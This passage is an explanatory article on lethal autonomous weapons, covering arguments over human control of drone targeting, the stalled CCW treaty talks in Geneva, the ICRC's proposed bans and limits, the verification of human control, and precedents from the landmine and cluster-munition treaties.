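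Speed matters most against incoming missiles, and the American directive already exempts those defences from senior review. For other targets, software can save time while people still approve each strike. In a US exercise, 20 soldiers using Maven handled a targeting workload that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Vision of Humanity. That comparison doesn't show whether they checked the targets as carefully.

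A shortage of pilots is a serious problem for Ukraine. But pilots spend most of their time flying, and software can take over the flying without also choosing the target. An operator who spent a minute on each decision could review up to 60 targets an hour, provided the drones' requests didn't all arrive at once and the communication links worked.

The British official's argument rests on **adversaries' conduct**, but an enemy's indifference to human control doesn't prove that giving it up works. Russia's autonomous drone in Zaporizhzhia, for example, flew into a wall. If such drones began to win battles, the pressure to copy them would be hard to resist. Small Wars Journal warns that units might then start removing human control before any government had decided to allow it.

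### Why some officers want to keep it

One selfish reason for commanders to want a person to choose the target is to avoid friendly fire. Russia and Ukraine both use the Soviet-designed T-72, and a detector that recognises the tank can't distinguish a Russian one from a Ukrainian one. But an operator may know that a friendly unit moved into the area an hour ago.

Ruben Gallego, a US senator and former Marine, raised this danger when he questioned the rushed revision of the directive. Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. As DefenseScoop reports, he added that one bad incident could lead an ally to close its bases or airspace to US forces. An enemy might cause such an incident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

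The second reason is predictability. An officer who sends infantry down a road needs to know that his own drones won't attack anything there. According to Semafor, a senior US special operations officer urged troops to make sure AI uses force only against their intended targets. Anthony King, who studies war at the University of Exeter, thinks human control is still more effective as well as more ethical.

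An army that acts for these reasons protects its own soldiers better than civilians. A commander with no friendly troops in an enemy-held town has little to fear if a drone attacks the wrong truck there, and he may be the first to ask for a waiver.

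## Why is there no treaty, and what have states agreed instead?

A government can waive its own policy on autonomous weapons more easily than a treaty, but no treaty deals specifically with these weapons. The main reason is that states have discussed them in the CCW, where a single government can block a decision. In November 2026 the CCW's members agreed to spend two years writing an "instrument", but they didn't decide whether it would be legally binding.

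The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) covers particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary bombs, through separate protocols, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. Members have adopted five, the latest in 2003. They held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they endorsed eleven nonbinding guiding principles, which affirm that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. The principles don't ban anything.

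After that, progress was mostly small changes in what the experts were allowed to write. In 2021 they were told to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they were told to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch delegation described this to other governments as "a carefully crafted formula" (Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). Both governments that wanted a treaty and those that wanted voluntary guidelines could accept it.

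Meanwhile, pressure grew outside the CCW. In October 2023 António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric urged governments to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. That December the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. It has taken up the subject again every year since.

### How one state can block the rest

The CCW decides by consensus, so one state can block a decision that the other 127 support, whether it concerns procedure or rules on weapons. In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted observers such as campaign groups, so the members had to meet informally instead (Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). Reaching Critical Will reported that the next annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate.

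A government often doesn't need to use its veto, because others weaken the text to avoid it. The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) also worked on the understanding, stated in its draft, that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a delegation could accept a paragraph for months and still reject it at the end of the talks.

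There is a serious case for requiring consensus. Japan argued in 2024 that rules would be effective only if the states with the most advanced technology took part. A protocol that Russia, China and the United States refuse to join would not restrict their weapons. CCW members also reached consensus in 1995 to ban blinding lasers, before any army had used them in war, and 111 states had joined that protocol by May 2026. But armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers, whereas several now see autonomy as central to how they will fight.

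### What the proposed rules would ban

The ICRC published the best-known proposal in 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those designed or used to target people. It would restrict all other autonomous weapons. Cordula Droege, the ICRC's director for international law, says the organization doesn't want to ban every autonomous weapon, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026).

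Any other autonomous weapon would have to stay within four limits:

- **Target:** only objects that are military by nature, such as a tank or an air-defence radar.
- **Place:** only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- **Scale:** a limited area, time and number of attacks.
- **Supervision:** a person who can intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

The elements the CCW experts adopted in September 2026 partly resemble these limits. They call for a responsible human chain of command, appropriate limits on target type, duration and area, and a way to deactivate the weapon where feasible, but they contain neither ban. The ICRC complained that the experts had agreed only to restate general principles of the law of war, and that a ban on unpredictable weapons had been dropped despite broad support. This comes from 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026),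 a Japanese news report that gives the fullest account of the documents.

The ban on unpredictable weapons would be hard to apply because nobody can list every image that a neural network would classify as a truck. A strict reading would cover every drone that uses a camera to pick targets, while a loose one would allow a developer to comply by measuring how often the detector errs in trials. A usable treaty would have to specify the tests and perhaps a maximum error rate.

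The other rules are clearer. The table applies them to the reported combat uses, assuming in each case that the report is accurate.

| Reported use | Ban on targeting people | Limits on other weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx firing at missiles | Doesn't apply | Allowed |
| Harpy attacking radars | Doesn't apply | Breaks the supervision limit |
| Kargu-2 in Libya | Forbidden if it was searching for fighters | Breaks the supervision limit if it was searching for vehicles |
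| "Terminator" test | Forbidden if the software searched for people | Breaks the supervision limit in any case |
| Ukrainian tests in Crimea | Doesn't apply to depots and equipment | Break the supervision limit; fuel depots also break the target limit |
| Zaporizhzhia strike | Doesn't apply | Breaks the limits on target, place and supervision |
| Hornet strike with an operator's approval | Doesn't apply | Don't apply |

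The proposed ban on targeting people attracts the most attention, but it would not have covered the strike that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, because the software was apparently searching for propane tanks. It also would not protect a truck driver, since the weapon targets the truck. A developer could comply by training a detector on vehicles instead of soldiers, and many of the same people would still die. The proposed rules on where the weapons may be used and how they must be supervised would forbid more of the reported attacks.

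### Is it worse to be killed by a machine?

Droege calls machines targeting people a moral line that nobody should cross. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, developed the argument in a 2013 report and later articles. A machine attacks when data from its sensors match a profile. It doesn't understand that it is ending a life, and no human has considered whether this particular person should die or might deserve mercy. Heyns thought this reduced the victim to an object. If he was right, the attack would be wrong even if the machine never made a mistake and its victim was an enemy soldier.

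The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubts that dignity is a strong enough reason for a ban. A soldier killed by mortar fire gets no more individual consideration than one killed by a self-targeting drone, and a human pilot may kill out of hatred. If autonomous weapons harmed fewer civilians, banning them to protect dignity would also lead to more civilian deaths.

This reply is effective against the claim that machine killing is always worse than shelling. It is less effective against objections to software that sorts people, such as a detector that marks every man of fighting age, because such a detector makes a man's appearance a reason to kill him, whereas a shell doesn't classify its victims.

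But a government can support the ban without settling this question. A soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender may not be a lawful target, and software is bad at judging either condition. This problem doesn't arise with equipment such as a radar. That practical difference is the stronger reason to have a stricter rule for people than for equipment.

### The vote in New York

On 29 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The resolution passed by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Russia, the United States, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against (Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*), and China abstained. The United States had voted for the Assembly's first resolution on the subject in 2023.

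The committee's vote is a recommendation to the full Assembly, which normally holds its own vote in December. The totals can differ because some delegations miss one of the votes. In 2023, 164 states supported the resolution in committee and 152 in the Assembly. Neither vote creates a legal obligation.

The figure of 163 also overstates support for a treaty, since an "instrument" could be a set of voluntary guidelines. In August, campaigners at Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Halfway through the November conference, they counted 98 in favour of binding rules, still only about half the world's governments (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

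### What the Geneva conference decided

When the CCW's review conference opened on 16 November, governments had three main proposals to consider. The table compares them with the mandate that they adopted in the early hours of 21 November:

| | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian committee chair | A protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
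| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided status | 2028 | 10 a year |

The seven states were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They argued that governments should settle their remaining disagreements in negotiations instead of repeating the same discussions. The United States replied that governments could update a non-binding text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

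Russia resisted negotiating anything binding. On the first day it blocked the agenda, and the conference never adopted one. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that most states backed Schialer's proposal early in the week, but that by Thursday evening the draft was full of alternative wording. The proposed "protocol" became a "framework protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, the screen showed a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3:30.

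Magnus Løvold, who wrote this account, favours a treaty, and the talks were private. But the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, confirmed that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Israel as a third main opponent of binding rules, alongside Russia and the United States.

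Under the adopted text, the experts are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" that sets out how the law of war applies to these weapons and how states should implement it. They will also consider whether the law needs further development. Their report to the members' meeting in 2028 must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. The next session runs from 1 to 5 March 2027.

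ABC Color wrongly reported that states had agreed to open formal negotiations, the term Russia had refused to accept. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it missed the deadline Guterres had set, Anews reported. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch objected that the agreement didn't establish the steps needed to adopt new rules.

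Nakamitsu has a point, because the experts may now draft a complete text instead of a list of elements. But they will have only 20 days over two years, fewer days than the seven states wanted for 2027 alone. A binding protocol could then be vetoed at two more points, when the experts make their recommendation and when the members decide whether to adopt it. If adopted, it would bind only the governments that ratified it. A binding protocol in 2028 is unlikely unless the United States and Russia both change their position.

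### Would binding rules make a difference?

The American objection that existing law is enough is partly right. The Zaporizhzhia strike was probably unlawful already, and a government that ignores the current rules may ignore new ones. But existing law is less useful to an army that wants to comply, because it sets no specific limit on how long a drone may search unsupervised or how many farm lorries its detector may mistake for army trucks. Specific rules would let such an army know before launch whether the attack was permitted. CCW members saw a need for a specific rule in 1995, when they banned blinding lasers even though weapons that cause unnecessary suffering were already illegal.

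A second worry is that rivals would cheat or, as Russia might, refuse to join. How much a country would lose by obeying depends on which attacks only an unsupervised weapon can make. Today these are mostly attacks on moving vehicles beyond the range of a reliable link, since the ICRC's rules would still allow terminal guidance. Countries would lose little for now by giving up machine attacks on people, because piloted drones kill soldiers very effectively. If jamming improves, they would lose more by giving up either kind of attack.

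A treaty could reduce this problem by including a right to retaliate. Many states joined the 1925 ban on using poison gas but reserved the right to use gas if an enemy did so first, which made the ban easier to accept. A similar right would be a poor fit for autonomous weapons if the aim is to protect civilians, because retaliation would endanger them too.

Verification is a harder problem. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for human approval may choose its own targets after a software update. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that armies keep records of human control over each attack and protect them with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code no longer matches.

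An army could record which target the operator marked and when, keep the file secret, and send its hash, a short code computed from the file, to an outside body within the hour. If someone later claims that the drone chose the target, inspectors could ask for the file, recalculate the hash and check that nobody has changed the file since the hash was sent. With a 32-byte hash, 200,000 flights a month would produce only 6.4 megabytes of hashes. The method suits terminal guidance because the operator marks the target before the link fails, so the ground station can record it.

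The hash can't show that the original record was true. An army could also leave some drones out of the scheme, but it would then have nothing to show inspectors if one of those drones hit a bus. Rules about hardware would be easier to check. If a treaty required a working communications link on every weapon that selects its own targets, a wreck with a camera and a target detector but no antenna or cable would be strong evidence of a violation. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia reported finding that combination.

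Arms treaties can work without full verification. The 1997 landmine treaty has no permanent inspectors and relies largely on members' annual reports, yet its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. But the biological weapons treaty has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining it. Reports and wreckage would probably expose widespread use of banned drones, but not a small stock that an army was keeping for a major war.

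The last objection is that a ban comes too late, but governments banned landmines after armies had laid millions of them. Tests of autonomous drones by some armies therefore don't by themselves make it too late, and such drones still appear to account for a small share of attacks. A treaty can't remove object detectors, which are free to download, and the UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals could obtain weapons that target people, as Anews notes. Droege warned that it would become much harder to put "the genie" back in the bottle. If governments wait, more armies may come to depend on autonomous drones, and more governments may vote as Washington did in October.

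### Could willing states leave the CCW?

Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots had said before the conference that a mandate that did not aim for a protocol would be "a meaningless waste of resources". States have left the CCW process twice before.

In 1996 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons tightened their rules on landmines but couldn't agree on a ban. Canada invited willing governments to sign one in Ottawa the following year. They finished the text in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, so the United States could not impose the exceptions it wanted. In December, 122 states signed. In February 2007 Norway began a similar effort to ban cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and 107 states adopted the treaty in May 2008.

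Both treaties changed what their members did, and members have destroyed nearly 1.5 million cluster munitions as well as the mines. But Russia, China and the United States joined neither. In 2023 the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine, which had not joined the cluster munitions treaty. In 2024 it also approved anti-personnel mines for Ukraine, although Ukraine had joined the landmine treaty.

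Members can also leave a treaty, as Lithuania did when it withdrew from the cluster-munition treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then withdrew from the landmine treaty, and the last of these withdrawals took effect in February 2026. All five border Russia, which had never accepted the ban and was using mines in Ukraine. Under the landmine treaty, a member at war can't complete its withdrawal until the war ends, so Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations instead, although the treaty has no provision for that.

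These withdrawals are a bad sign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Governments near Russia gave up the landmine ban, which had almost thirty years of support, when they felt threatened, and they would have more reason to keep drones that work under jamming. Campaigners against landmines could also point to thousands of civilians maimed every year, while campaigners against autonomous weapons have only a handful of documented deaths and can seldom prove that a machine chose the target.

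The General Assembly offers another route, since it decides by majority. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a conference that required consensus. A few days later, its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do something similar, but they would first need a text. Some of the 163 states that asked the CCW to negotiate may also not want to bypass it, so the 98 states that Stop Killer Robots counted are a better guide to likely support.

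Supporters could negotiate a separate treaty without abandoning the CCW. In 2008, some governments discussed cluster munitions in the CCW while others finished the separate treaty on them. A treaty among willing states would not have prevented the Zaporizhzhia strike, because Russia would almost certainly have stayed out. It could have more effect on countries that buy and export these weapons. For example, if Germany joined a treaty based on the ICRC's rules, Helsing could still sell the HX-2 with an operator who picks each target, but not with a mode that finds and attacks soldiers by itself.
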